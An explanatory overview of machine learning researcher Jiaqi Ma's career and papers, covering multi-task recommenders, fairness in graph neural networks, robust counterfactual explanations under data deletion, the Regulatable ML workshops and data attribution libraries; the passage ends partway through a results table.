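# Jiaqi Ma: career and research, from graph learning to regulatable machine learning

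## Career and doctoral research

Jiaqi Ma is a machine learning researcher and an assistant professor in the School of Information Sciences at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. His current research concerns how training data affect what an AI model does, and what that means for the people who supplied the data. Before that he worked mainly on recender systems, which pick the videos or products that a website shows each user, and on graph learning, which uses data points that are linked to one another. Other researchers share his name, including at UCLA and Wuhan University, and he signs his recent papers Jiaqi W. Ma.

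Ma studied automation at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then earned a doctorate at the University of Michigan's School of Information under Qiaozhu Mei, interning at Google early on. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences hired him in July 2022, while he was still a doctoral candidate. According to the school's *Ma to join iSchool faculty* (2022), he would first spend 2022–23 as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, where he worked with Himabindu Lakkaraju, and start at Illinois in August 2023. At the time, the school described his field as machine learning for networks, rankings and data with missing values. By 2026, when the US National Science Foundation gave him an early-career award, his subject was data attribution, which means estimating how much each training example, or group of examples, affected what a model does.

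In this later work, Ma repeatedly examines how a model would behave if some of its training data had been absent. The direct method is to delete one example, retrain the model from scratch and compare the outputs. The difference is that example's leave-one-out influence. Doing this for every example in a large dataset would take as many training runs as there are examples, so in practice researchers need approximations. Knowing this influence matters to someone who wants their records deleted, and to a musician who wants payment for songs in a training set. In the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Ma receives NSF CAREER award* (2026), Ma said that the field still has "a limited understanding of how individual training examples shape a model's behavior".

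Of the two early papers below, the 2018 paper is about what several prediction tasks can share inside one model. The 2021 paper shows how the choice of training examples determines who gets accurate predictions. This is closer to leave-one-out influence, though neither paper measures it.

### Multi-gate mixture-of-experts

A recommender system usually has to predict more than one thing, for example whether a user will watch a film and whether the user will like it afterwards. Multi-task learning trains a single network to make all these predictions. In the standard design, the shared-bottom model, the input *x* passes through one shared network *f* and then through a small separate network, or tower, for each task. This saves computation, but because every task uses the same parameters in *f*, conflicting tasks can make each other's predictions worse.

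Ma, Zhao and colleagues, in *Modeling Task Relationships in Multi-task Learning with Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts* (2018), replaced the shared network with several smaller ones, called experts, which all the tasks can use. Ma did the work as a Google intern, and his five co-authors were all at Google. Mixtures of experts already existed, with one gate that weighted the experts' outputs. The new element was a separate gate for each task. For task *k*, with *n* experts, the prediction is

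$$y_k = h_k\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_k(x)_i \, f_i(x)\Big), \qquad g_k(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_k x).$$

Here $f_i$ is the *i*-th expert, $h_k$ is the tower for task *k*, and $W_k$ is a learned matrix. The softmax turns the gate's raw outputs into positive weights that sum to one. Closely related tasks can weight the same experts heavily, while unrelated tasks use different ones, without anyone specifying in advance which tasks are related. The weights also depend on *x*, so one task can mix the experts differently for different users. The gates add very few parameters.

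Researchers can't control how related real tasks are, so Ma and colleagues first built pairs of artificial tasks. Each label was a linear function of the input plus a sum of sine waves and a little noise, and the angle between the two tasks' weight vectors set how related the tasks were. They compared three models of about equal size: a shared-bottom model, a mixture of eight experts with one gate, and the same mixture with a gate for each task. They ran each setting 200 times with new data and starting values. The one-gate and multi-gate models did equally well when the two tasks were identical, but when the correlation fell to 0.5, the one-gate model became clearly worse while the multi-gate model hardly changed. The shared-bottom model was worst on average throughout.

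However, the best runs of all three models reached about the same loss. A shared-bottom network could therefore learn both tasks, but its training often ended at a poor solution. Much of the gain in this test came from more reliable training rather than greater capacity.

The results on real census data are weaker. Using records of 299,285 American adults, the group predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 and, as a second task, whether the person had never married. They scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Over 400 runs, the multi-gate model averaged 0.9359 on income, against 0.9295 for the shared-bottom model and 0.9361 for an existing model called cross-stitch. When college education replaced income, the multi-gate model came first with 0.8826, and the runner-up had 0.8823. Ma and colleagues attributed this win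 to the second pair of tasks being less related than the first, but they reported a higher correlation for the second pair (0.24) than for the first (0.18). The claim that separate gates help most when tasks differ therefore rests on the artificial data.

The Google experiments are stronger evidence because they measured real users' behaviour. The group tested the multi-gate model on a Google system that recommended content to billions of users, with one task for engagement (such as clicks) and another for satisfaction (such as likes). The system already used a shared-bottom model in production, which raised the live satisfaction metric by 19.72% and lowered engagement by 0.22% compared with a model trained on engagement alone. The multi-gate model improved on the shared-bottom model by 2.65% in satisfaction and 0.25% in engagement, both significant at the 95% level. The group did not test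 cross-stitch live because it would have doubled the time needed to serve each recommendation.

Researchers at Google soon used the design in a ranking system for one of the world's largest video platforms, which Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues described in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019). Zhe Zhao and Lichan Hong, who had worked on the 2018 paper, were co-authors, but Ma was not. Tang, Liu and colleagues identify the platform as YouTube in *Progressive Layered Extraction (PLE)* (2020).

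Tang and colleagues at Tencent also found that multi-task models in their video recommender tended to improve one prediction at the expense of another, which they called the seesaw phenomenon. Multi-gate mixture-of-experts did better than the other existing models and beat separate single-task models on both main tasks, but on one of them the margin was only 0.0001. The Tencent team argued that because all tasks draw on all experts, signals useful to one task reach another as noise. Their successor model reserves some experts for each task. In live use, it raised views by 2.23% and watch time by 1.84% over earlier multi-task models.

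Researchers still refer to the 2018 design. *SMES* (2026), on industrial recommendation, credits it with better results where tasks have little in common, and lists later fixes for problems such as expert collapse, in which some experts stop contributing. *Beyond a Single Story* (2026) is one of the few papers to examine what the gates learn. In a model with three experts and data from TripAdvisor, the gates for cleanliness and rooms each put over 98% of their weight on one expert, and the gate for service put 99% on another. The gate for the overall rating spread its weight over all three (21%, 35% and 44%). In this model, at least, the gates separated the tasks as Ma's group had intended.

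According to Jiaqi Ma's page at the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, his recommender research has been used in production systems at companies such as Google and Alibaba, but the page doesn't name any particular paper. The 2018 work is an obvious candidate for the research used at Google, but Ma wrote two more papers with the same Google group, one on two-stage recommenders (2020) and one on learning from partial rankings (2021).

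### Subgroup generalization in graph neural networks

A graph neural network makes predictions about linked items, called nodes, by combining each node's features with those of the nodes it is linked to. In a typical task, the whole graph is visible but only a few nodes have labels, and the model predicts the rest. Standard theory about how well a model performs on new cases assumes that the cases are drawn independently from one distribution, an assumption that linked nodes violate.

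In *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Ma, Deng and Mei (2021) derived a generalization guarantee that holds for any group of unlabelled nodes, without assuming that nodes are independent and identically distributed. A graph neural network first blends each node's features with those of its neighbours. Intuitively, if an unlabelled node's blended features are close to those of a labelled node, the model will treat the two alike, and their true labels probably match. The model has little basis for predicting the label of a node that isn't close to any labelled node.

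To make this precise, let $g_i$ be the blended features of node *i*, $V_0$ the labelled training nodes and $V_m$ the group in question. The group's distance from the training set is

$$\epsilon_m = \max_{j \in V_m} \min_{i \in V_0} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert_2 .$$

Here, $\epsilon_m$ is the largest distance from any member of the group to its nearest training node. By the theorem, with high probability, the expected error on the group is at most the model's loss on the training nodes plus a term of order $cK\epsilon_m$ and some further terms, where *K* is the number of classes and *c* measures how fast the label probabilities can change as the features change. The further terms shrink as the number of training nodes grows, but the distance term shrinks only if some of the added nodes are near the group.

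The proof needs several assumptions:

- Nodes with similar blended features have similar label probabilities, and the labels are independent of each other once those features are known.
- The group divides evenly among the training nodes, each of which has its own equal-sized cluster of nearby members.
- The expected loss on the group is not much larger than that on the training nodes when there are many of them.
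- Feature values and model weights stay bounded.

The second of these is a strong assumption. Ma and colleagues say it is stricter than necessary and that they kept it to simplify the analysis. The theorem also covers only networks that do all their blending first and predict afterwards, which excludes GCN and GAT, two of the most common types. Because the theorem gives an upper bound, a distant group has a weaker guarantee but does not necessarily do worse. Evidence that distant groups do worse had to come from experiments.

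The group trained four kinds of graph neural network, including GCN and GAT, on three citation networks, whose nodes are scientific articles. They labelled 20 random nodes per class, tested on 1,000 others and repeated each experiment 40 times. They sorted the test nodes by distance from the nearest training node and divided them into five equal groups. Accuracy fell with distance for every model on every dataset, except for the APPNP model on the Cora network. Measuring distance by counting links along the shortest path to a training node gave a similar pattern. Sorting nodes by centrality, meaning how well connected they are, mostly gave no clear trend. An exception was a much larger network where 60% of the nodes were in the training set.

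An ordinary neural network, which ignores the links, also did worse on distant nodes, which at first seemed to complicate the findings. Ma and colleagues suspected that linked articles have similar features, so they added random noise to weaken that similarity. The ordinary network's decline then disappeared on two datasets and shrank on the third, while the graph models still did worse on distant nodes.

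In a further experiment, the group changed which nodes had labels but kept 20 per class. For one class, they took 15 of the 20 from the most central tenth of the nodes, and for all the others they took 15 from the least central tenth. The graph models then wrongly assigned many more nodes to the favoured class than after even sampling, while the ordinary network showed no such trend. Changing which nodes were labelled was enough to change predictions elsewhere in the graph.

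This is a fairness problem because a person can get worse predictions merely for having nobody nearby in the network who was in the training set. Research on fairness usually compares groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as gender or race, and that comparison could miss this disparity. Ma (2022) adds in his dissertation, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning on Graph Data*, that people's positions in a social network often reflect their socioeconomic status. A gap in accuracy between parts of a network could therefore become a gap between social groups, though this is an inference, since the experiments used citation and product networks rather than networks of people.

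In a follow-up with Ziqiao Ma, Joyce Chai and Mei, Jiaqi Ma developed a remedy using active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the items a person should label. The method splits the graph into parts and picks representative nodes from each, so that fewer nodes are far from a labeled one. Jiaqi Ma reports that it improved both overall accuracy and fairness between groups.

### The dissertation

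Ma's dissertation connects his graph research by defining a trustworthy model as one that stays reliable under "exceptional conditions". To apply this definition, a researcher starts with an application and a normal condition in which the model behaves well, then looks for conditions in which it doesn't. Unfairness is worse performance on part of the population, and vulnerability to attack is worse performance on tampered data. Ma preferred this approach to the usual list of separate topics, such as fairness, robustness and privacy, because the topics interact and each can mean conflicting things. Their importance also depends on the application. A self-driving car is easier to attack than a closed medical records system because it takes in data from the open street, while privacy matters more for the medical records.

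The four technical chapters follow this scheme. One shows that an attacker who can see only a few nodes of a social network can still mislead a graph neural network. Another deals with graphs whose links indicate that the outcomes of two nodes are correlated, information that many popular models use poorly. The word "exceptional" fits this case loosely, since Ma says such correlations occur in many real-world graphs. The last two chapters cover the subgroup result and the active learning method, and the recommender work is not included.

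Mei co-wrote all four studies. Shuangrui Ding shared first authorship with Ma on the attack paper. Bo Chang of Google and Xuefei Zhang of Michigan worked on the paper on correlated outcomes. Outside the dissertation, Weijing Tang and the statistician Ji Zhu worked with Ma and Mei on models for partly labelled graphs and for survival data. At Google, Zhao, Hong, Xinyang Yi and Ed Chi were Ma's mentors and managers. Junwei Deng, who shared first authorship of the subgroup paper, was a master's student at Michigan at the time. Deng worked at Intel until 2023 and then became Ma's doctoral student at Illinois.

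Ma left explainability out of the definition because he considered it a possible remedy for problems such as unfairness, not a problem of the same kind. But soon afterward, at Harvard, he treated explanations as something the law might require in their own right.

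## Regulatable machine learning: the Harvard research and the workshops

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the bank tells the applicant that she would qualify if she earned $5,000 more. She finds a better-paid job and applies again. Meanwhile, other customers have asked the bank to delete their data, and the bank has updated the model to remove their records' influence. The update has slightly moved the boundary between approval and rejection, so the bank turns her down again.

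The bank's advice is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what a person would have to change to get a different decision from a model. It is one way to honour the right to explanation, the principle that people may ask for an explanation of automated decisions that affect them. The other customers were using the right to be forgotten, the principle that people may have their data deleted. Ma and his co-authors take this to include removing the data's effect on trained models. At Harvard he worked on making the two rights compatible. This was an early example of what he and his colleagues soon called regulatable machine learning, research on building and testing models so that developers can meet legal and policy requirements and others can check that they have.

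### The conflict between the two rights

Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to Be Forgotten*, had already shown that deleting training records can undermine such advice. The old advice may stop working, or the bank may issue new advice that requires the applicant to change more than she was first told. The researchers searched for the records whose deletion would do the most harm, and found that deleting as few as two could invalidate up to 95% of the advice that popular methods had produced.

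For linear regression, Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that the model's parameters change most when the deleted record is unlike the others and the model fits it badly. The 95% figure is a worst case, because the researchers picked the records for the damage their deletion would cause. Real customers have no reason to coordinate their requests this way, but a bank can't choose who asks for deletion. The researchers did not propose a new way of generating advice that would avoid the problem.

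Whether the failed advice also breaks the law depends on what the right to explanation covers. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually used to reach an automated decision about them. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also includes a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems. But both rights concern a decision already made, and neither guarantees that a person who acts on the explanation will succeed later, so the conflict is clearer in practice than in law.

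### ROCERF

Ma, Satyapriya Krishna and Himabindu Lakkaraju developed ROCERF (Robust Counterfactual Explanations under the Right to be Forgotten) to address the conflict between the right to explanation and the right to be forgotten. *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right...* (2023) describes it as the first algorithm to do so. Krishna and Ma contributed equally to the paper.

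An ordinary counterfactual explanation starts from the applicant's present features, $x_0$. The model gives any set of features *x* a score $f(x)$, and the bank approves the loan if the score is at least zero. The explanation is the *x* closest to $x_0$ that meets this condition. This *x* usually has a score of exactly zero, so if a deletion lowers that score at all, the bank would refuse an applicant who had followed the explanation.

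Krishna and colleagues added a stricter condition: the applicant must still qualify after the deletion of any *k* of the *n* training records. If $f_S$ is the model retrained without a set of records *S*, the problem becomes

$$\min_x \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_S(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } S \text{ with } |S| = k.$$

To check this directly, the bank would have to retrain the model once for every possible set of *k* records, or "*n* choose *k*" times. With 1,000 records and three deletions, that is 166,167,000 models.

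ROCERF avoids the retraining with an influence function, a formula that approximates leave-one-out influence from gradients. For a set of deleted records, the approximate new score is

$$\tilde f_S(x) = f(x) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} a_i(x), \qquad a_i(x) = \beta(x)^{\top} H^{-1} g_i .$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on record *i*, which measures how strongly that record pulls on the model's parameters. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying $g_i$ by the inverse of *H* estimates how far the parameters would move if the record were removed. $\beta(x)$ measures how the score at *x* responds to a small change in the parameters. All of these can be computed from the original model, without training another one.

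In this approximation the effects of separate deletions simply add up. The worst possible set of *k* deletions therefore consists of the *k* records with the most negative values of $a_i(x)$, and a single test replaces all the others:

$$f(x) + \frac{1}{n}\,\big(\text{sum of the } k \text{ lowest } a_i(x)\big) \ \ge\ \delta .$$

The constant $\delta$ is a safety margin for errors in the approximation. The test's running time grows linearly with the number of training records rather than the number of possible sets.

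In an invented example, a model has 1,000 training records, and the advice would give the applicant a score of 0.04. The three most harmful deletions have terms of −12, −9 and −7, which add up to −28. Dividing by 1,000 gives −0.028, so the score after those deletions is about 0.04 − 0.028 = 0.012. This is still above zero, so the advice holds. An ordinary counterfactual explanation with a score of zero would have dropped below the boundary. With a safety margin of 0.02, the first piece of advice would also fail, and the method would have to look for a larger change.

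The terms depend on *x*, so the deletions that would hurt someone earning $5,000 more may not be the ones that would hurt someone earning $8,000 more. ROCERF therefore recalculates the terms for each candidate. It adds a penalty to candidates that fail the test, doubles the penalty's weight until it finds one that passes, and then searches between the last two weights for a solution that requires a smaller change.

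The additive formula can also underestimate the effect of deleting two nearly identical training records, a problem that does not appear in the example. Deleting one may change little because the other remains, while deleting both changes a lot. The margin $\delta$ has to cover such errors, and the right size depends on the model.

For regularised logistic regression, a simple linear model, Krishna and colleagues proved that a suitable $\delta$ makes the advice valid after any *k* deletions, provided that such advice exists, and that the extra change required of the applicant is at most a constant times *k*/*n*. A bank with a lot of data and few deletion requests could thus make its advice robust while asking applicants for almost no extra change. They extended the result to some nonlinear models, but acknowledged that its assumptions are strong for neural networks. They said that people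 often prefer simpler models where explanations matter most.

### How well the advice held up

The group tested ROCERF on three datasets: German Credit, which covers 1,000 bank customers; Adult, which covers the work, education and finances of 48,842 people; and COMPAS, which covers 18,876 defendants released on bail. They trained a logistic regression model and a three-layer neural network on each, and generated advice for every person in the test set with an unfavourable prediction. They then deleted between 0.5% and 5% of the training data at random, retrained the model and measured the share of the advice that still worked, which they call validity. They repeated this 100 times for each setting.

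They compared ROCERF with three existing methods. SCFE looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. C-CHVAE searches a compressed representation of the data, and ROAR looks for advice that survives small shifts in the model's parameters, whatever their cause. ROAR is the most similar to ROCERF, since deletions also shift the parameters. The table gives the average distance between a person's present features and the recommended ones. In each cell, the first number is for logistic regression and the second for the neural network.

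| Method | German Credit | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCFE | 0.82 / 1.18 | 0.78 / 0.97 | 1.04 / 1.00 |
| C-CHVAE | 8.51 / 4.45 | 5.93 / 5.98 | 3.79 / 8.83 |
| ROAR | 1.45 / 3.84 | 1.08 / 1.09 | 1.07 / 4.07 |
| ROCERF | 1.35 / 2.76 | 0.87 / 3.07 | 1.14 / 4.06 |

With logistic regression, ROCERF's validity was 100% in almost every setting and always higher than ROAR's. Its advice had a lower cost than ROAR's on two datasets and a slightly higher cost on Adult. SCFE's advice had the lowest cost on all three, but much of it failed even when 0.5% of the data was deleted. On COMPAS, protection against deletion raised the average cost only from 0.78 to 0.87.

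The neural network results are weaker. On COMPAS, ROCERF had the best validity, but people would have had to change almost three times as much as with ROAR (3.07 against 1.09). On Adult, ROCERF and ROAR were about equal on both measures. On German Credit, ROCERF matched ROAR's validity with smaller changes, but C-CHVAE had higher validity than either. German Credit is a poor test because the original network gave only 27 people in the test set an unfavourable prediction, and every method's validity rose to 100% when the group deleted more data. The group suspected that the decision boundary had moved so far that all 27 were now on the favourable side.

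A more general limitation is that the group deleted records at random, although ROCERF is meant to withstand the worst deletions, which are much harder to survive. In a fully trained model, the gradients sum to zero over the training set, and so do the terms $a_i(x)$. A random selection therefore mixes deletions that raise the score with deletions that lower it, and their effects largely cancel out. That may be why ROCERF also did well when the group removed 5% of the data at random, though they had set it to withstand the worst deletion of only 0.5%. A direct test would have deleted the records whose removal does the most harm and then retrained the model, much as Pawelczyk and colleagues had done to expose the problem.

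The proof covers the worst case only with a suitable safety margin, and the group set $\delta$ to zero in all these tests because that worked well in practice. So there is good evidence that ROCERF can protect simple models against ordinary deletion requests, but the support for its protection against the most damaging requests is theoretical.

### Fair unlearning and other work with Lakkaraju

Ma and Lakkaraju continued to work on explanations and data deletion. Ma's website lists a second 2023 paper with Krishna and Lakkaraju, on using explanations of language models to improve the models. It also shows that Ma helped teach a Harvard course on explainable AI that spring.

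Another project concerned machine unlearning, which means updating a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in the training set. Most efficient methods with guarantees assume that the training loss is a sum with a separate term for each person. In *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023), Oesterling, Ma and colleagues, including Lakkaraju, explain that many techniques for making models fair break this assumption because they compare people across groups, so deleting one person affects many terms. The team started with a penalty for giving different scores to people in two groups who have the same true outcome. They rewrote it as one long sum and derived an update that, like ROCERF, uses gradients and an inverse Hessian. By adding random noise during training, they could prove that the updated model is statistically hard to distinguish from one retrained from scratch. Both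 the noise and the fairness penalty reduce accuracy, so a developer who can accept only a small loss of accuracy must choose between more noise and a stronger penalty. The proof requires a well-behaved loss function, and methods without such a proof have to be tested to see whether the unlearning worked. Ma studied this testing with Yiwen Tu and Pingbang Hu in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024). A common test is to let an attacker guess which records were in the training data. They treated this as a game between the attacker and the unlearning algorithm, and designed a score based on how well the attacker does.

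### The Regulatable ML workshops

In December 2023, soon after Ma moved to Illinois, he and his colleagues held the first Workshop on Regulatable ML at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Its subtitle, "Towards Bridging the Gaps between Machine Learning Research and Regulations", repeats the opening words of the ROCERF paper's title, and its premise is similar. In their overview of the second workshop, the organisers wrote that it is hard to turn policies into algorithms and that "there may be inherent tensions between different regulatory principles" (RegML, 2024). The loan applicant's case illustrates both difficulties.

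Xudong Shen and colleagues had already used the word "regulatable" in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, earlier in 2023 than the first workshop. They examined two checklists for public bodies that buy AI systems and considered how far experts could verify each requirement. Some checks were already possible, some needed new technical methods, and others needed help from outside computer science. Shen's group was mainly concerned with whether anyone can check a system against a rule, while ROCERF deals with conflicts between two rules. The workshops covered both problems, and Shen was one of the ten organisers of the first, according to NeurIPS's *Regulatable ML* (2023).

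Ma was first on that list of organisers, and the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences calls him "one of the leading organizers". The programme (RegML, 2023) included talks on copyright and privacy, using sensitive data to detect bias, and monitoring medical devices after their release. Sandra Wachter, who with colleagues introduced the kind of counterfactual explanation that ROCERF builds on, spoke about EU regulation. A talk on the governance of biological design tools reflected some early interest in newer risks.

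Ma was again listed first among the organisers of the second workshop, held in Vancouver in December 2024, and gave the opening remarks, according to NeurIPS's *Regulatable ML* (2024). RegML's *Call for Papers* (2024) still asked for algorithms to support the right to explanation and the right to be forgotten, but it also invited work on generative models in the creative industries and on regulation to prevent catastrophic risks from artificial general intelligence. Yoshua Bengio spoke on regulating frontier AI (the most advanced models). Researchers presented posters on verifying international AI agreements and on liability for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

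By the third edition, in San Diego in December 2025, agents had become a central subject. The suggested topics in RegML's *Call for Papers* (2025) included ways of confining agents and tracing their data, independent audits, tests modelled on the EU AI Act's conformity assessments, and liability for harm that agents cause. They no longer included the two rights. NeurIPS's *Contributed Talk Session 1* (2025) included a talk on real-time guardrails for agents. Older concerns such as privacy remained on the programme, with Gary Howarth of the US standards agency NIST giving an invited talk, *Observations at the Intersection of Privacy and Machine Learning* (2025).

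NeurIPS's schedule listed Chirag Agarwal of the University of Virginia first among the 2025 organisers and Ma second. Agarwal, Ma, Lakkaraju, Sarah Tan and Ma's student Junwei Deng had been on the team every year. Announcing the workshop on Bluesky, Ma (2025) invited work "at the intersection between AI safety and regulatory frameworks". His profile there listed his interests as trustworthy machine learning, data attribution and copyright in generative AI. The workshop's turn towards agents is therefore better evidence of what the organisers wanted to discuss than of a change in Ma's research.

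The preliminary list of 102 workshops for December 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026) does not include a Regulatable ML workshop. The conference accepted fewer than a quarter of proposals and did not name the rejected ones, so it is unclear whether the organisers proposed a fourth edition.

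## The Illinois laboratory and its work on data attribution

While the workshops turned towards AI agents, Ma's group at Illinois, the TRAIS Lab, worked mainly on data attribution. At least three doctoral students name him as their adviser. The first two, Deng and Pingbang Hu, started in 2023, the year Ma arrived, so the lab has had little time to produce doctoral graduates. Hu had worked with Ma on graph neural networks, and went to Anthropic as an AI safety fellow in January 2026. Shixuan Liu, whom Ma had advised before the doctorate, started in August 2025.

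Some people who are not Ma's students also work with the group. Ting-Wei Li, who shared first authorship of the group's first software library, is supervised by Hanghang Tong but works extensively with Ma. Benhao Huang is listed with Ma and Deng on the TRAIS Lab's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, but the page doesn't give their roles. Regular co-authors include Han Zhao, Weijing Tang, Shichang Zhang of Harvard and Jiachen T. Wang of Princeton.

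### Three questions

Many of these people contributed to *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which has 28 authors, with Deng first and Ma last. The survey organises the field around three questions. The first is which behaviour of the model needs explaining, such as a single answer or the error rate on a test. The second is which part of the training data should get the credit, for example one document or everything by one author. The third is how to measure influence.

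The survey sorts the possible measures into four families. Influence functions, which ROCERF used, use the finished model to estimate the effect of removing a training example. Weighted marginal contributions average the difference an example makes when added to many subsets of the data. Training-dynamics methods track the model through training, and simulators learn from past training runs to predict the results of new ones.

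These families differ greatly in how much computation they need. Calculating weighted marginal contributions directly takes even more training runs than calculating leave-one-out influence, because each subset needs its own run. Training a large model even once takes a lot of computation, so Ma's group mostly builds gradient-based tools, which do not require a new run for each example.

### dattri and GraSS

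By 2024 researchers had proposed many approximations, but comparing them was difficult. *dattri* (2024), by Deng, Li and eight others including Ma, describes an open-source library that gives the methods a common interface in PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks. The library also includes low-level functions for building new methods, and benchmarks with trained models. It can handle models with about a billion parameters on one graphics processor (GPU), but not models that need several GPUs.

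The main obstacle at larger scale is the size of the gradients. Many attribution methods compare the gradients of training examples with the gradient of the output in question, and each gradient has one number for every parameter in the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, each gradient takes 14 gigabytes, so the gradients of a million training examples would take 14 petabytes.

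Hu, Joseph Melkonian, Tang, Zhao and Ma shrink the gradients before comparing them. The method in *GraSS* (2025) has three steps:

1. Keep a fixed subset of each gradient's entries, chosen at random or by a selection procedure, and discard the rest.
2. Mix the remaining entries into a much shorter list with a sparse random projection, in which each entry affects only a few of the totals.
3. Compare the short lists instead of the full gradients.

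With 8,192 numbers per example, the million gradients above would take about 16 gigabytes. Random projections roughly preserve how similar two gradients are, so the comparison still works.

The group tested accuracy by predicting how models would behave when retrained on random subsets of the data. A score of 1 would mean the predictions ranked the outcomes perfectly. For ResNet9, a small image classifier, a standard fast projection to 8,192 numbers took 81.9 seconds and scored 0.475. GraSS with selected entries was about 280 times as fast and slightly less accurate, taking 0.29 seconds and scoring 0.458. On a simpler network that classifies handwritten digits, the second step was unnecessary. Keeping 8,192 selected entries took 0.15 seconds and scored 0.437, while a dense projection took 10.8 seconds and scored 0.435.

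These times cover only the compression. Even the slow projections predicted the effects of changing the data only moderately well, which shows that the rest of the problem is hard. Hu reports that the method scales to models with billions of parameters.

### Following a model through training

Influence functions assume that training has settled at a well-defined best solution, which is rarely true of modern networks. Trajectory-based attribution avoids this assumption by following the actual sequence of training updates. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurate the method is and where its errors come from.

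They first needed a correct answer to compare with. They took one example *z* out of the update at step $t^*$, replayed the rest of training with the same batches, and recorded the change in the loss on a separate test example *v*. The usual formula, SGD-influence, approximates this change without the replay:

$$\Delta \approx \eta_{t^*}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, v)^{\top} \Big[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\Big] \nabla \ell(\theta_{t^*}, z).$$

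The gradient on the right represents the effect of *z* on the parameters $\theta$ at step $t^*$. Each factor in the product estimates how one later update changed that effect, using the learning rate $\eta_t$ (the size of the step) and the second derivatives $H_t$ of the loss. The gradient on the left converts the result into a change in the loss on *v* at the final step, *T*.

Deng and colleagues distinguish three sources of error. Configuration error arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one the developer used. Algorithm error comes from treating the effect of a small change as linear. System error comes from rounding and from small unpredictable differences between GPU runs, which affect retraining too.

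The most important configuration error is assuming the wrong optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent, but developers of modern models nearly always use AdamW, which scales each parameter's update using running averages of past gradients. Removing a training example therefore changes the scaling as well as the gradient. The group's corrected formula, AdamW-influence, accounts for both changes.

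The group measured the errors by scoring examples with both formulas on a small digit-recognition network and comparing the scores with the replays. The optimiser's share of the error was the amount by which the error fell when the group switched formulas. Nearly all the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation, and system error was small.

The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true effects for three of the four models, at the highest and lowest learning rates tested.

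| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped in every setting, but the largest percentage gain, 500%, only raised a correlation from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still too low to be useful. Larger learning rates make the straight-line approximation worse at each step, and the errors build up over the rest of training, so estimates are least reliable for examples used early on. If a developer paid contributors according to these scores, the payments would be less reliable for people whose work happened to come early in training.

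The first remedy is to match the formula to the optimiser. The second is to estimate the error for each example with a formula that doesn't need a replay. On the two digit-reading networks, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error.

Deng and colleagues also give advice on data selection, which means using attribution to choose training data. A developer can score each candidate example by its estimated effect *K* training steps later. A larger *K* captures more of that effect but also adds more error. In all four settings tested, choosing examples during training with a small or moderate *K* did at least as well as scoring them after a full run and then retraining. The best *K* was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001, so the group recommends tuning *K* and the learning rate together. The largest model had about a billion parameters,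 and the study did not cover image generators or reinforcement learning.

### dattri-LLM

In September 2026 the group released a library for much larger models. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe it; Tongli Zhou works at Google, and the other authors are Deng, Hu and Ma. The library works as follows:

1. During ordinary training, it records each layer's input and the gradient at its output. The developer only has to wrap the training command, without rewriting it.
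2. It stores these two pieces or multiplies them together to form the full gradient, and can compress either form, for example with GraSS.
3. For each layer and operation, it estimates which form needs less arithmetic and uses that one.
4. It passes the gradients to the chosen attribution method, which scores the training examples.

The choice between the pieces and the full gradient in the third step does not change the scores, because both contain the same information. The pieces are usually better for short texts and wide layers. For example, in a layer with 3,584 inputs and 3,584 outputs, they take less space than the full gradient for texts of up to about 1,800 tokens (words or parts of words).

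Liu and colleagues compared the library with LogIX, Kronfluence and Bergson, using four GPUs and Qwen models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. On average, it was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor in each setting, though its advantage was smaller on the largest models. With the simplest method, which only compares gradients, it processed 613 training texts per second against 177 on the smallest model, and 6.9 against 4.9 on the largest. It was the only library that could run two more complex methods, which also estimate the curvature of the loss, on the 72- and 110-billion-parameter models.

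The library makes attribution possible for very large models, but not yet for all their training data. Each test scored only 512 texts, about 262,000 tokens. At 6.9 texts per second, scoring a trillion tokens on the same four GPUs would take about nine years.

The accuracy tests used smaller models. The group briefly fine-tuned each one on 512 texts, then repeated the fine-tuning 50 times, leaving out a different text each time. It compared the estimated effects of these omissions on 64 other texts with the true effects. The table gives the rank correlation and the time needed to score all 64. MAGIC and TrackStar are other researchers' methods, run in Bergson.

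| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 / 1,137 s | out of memory | out of memory |
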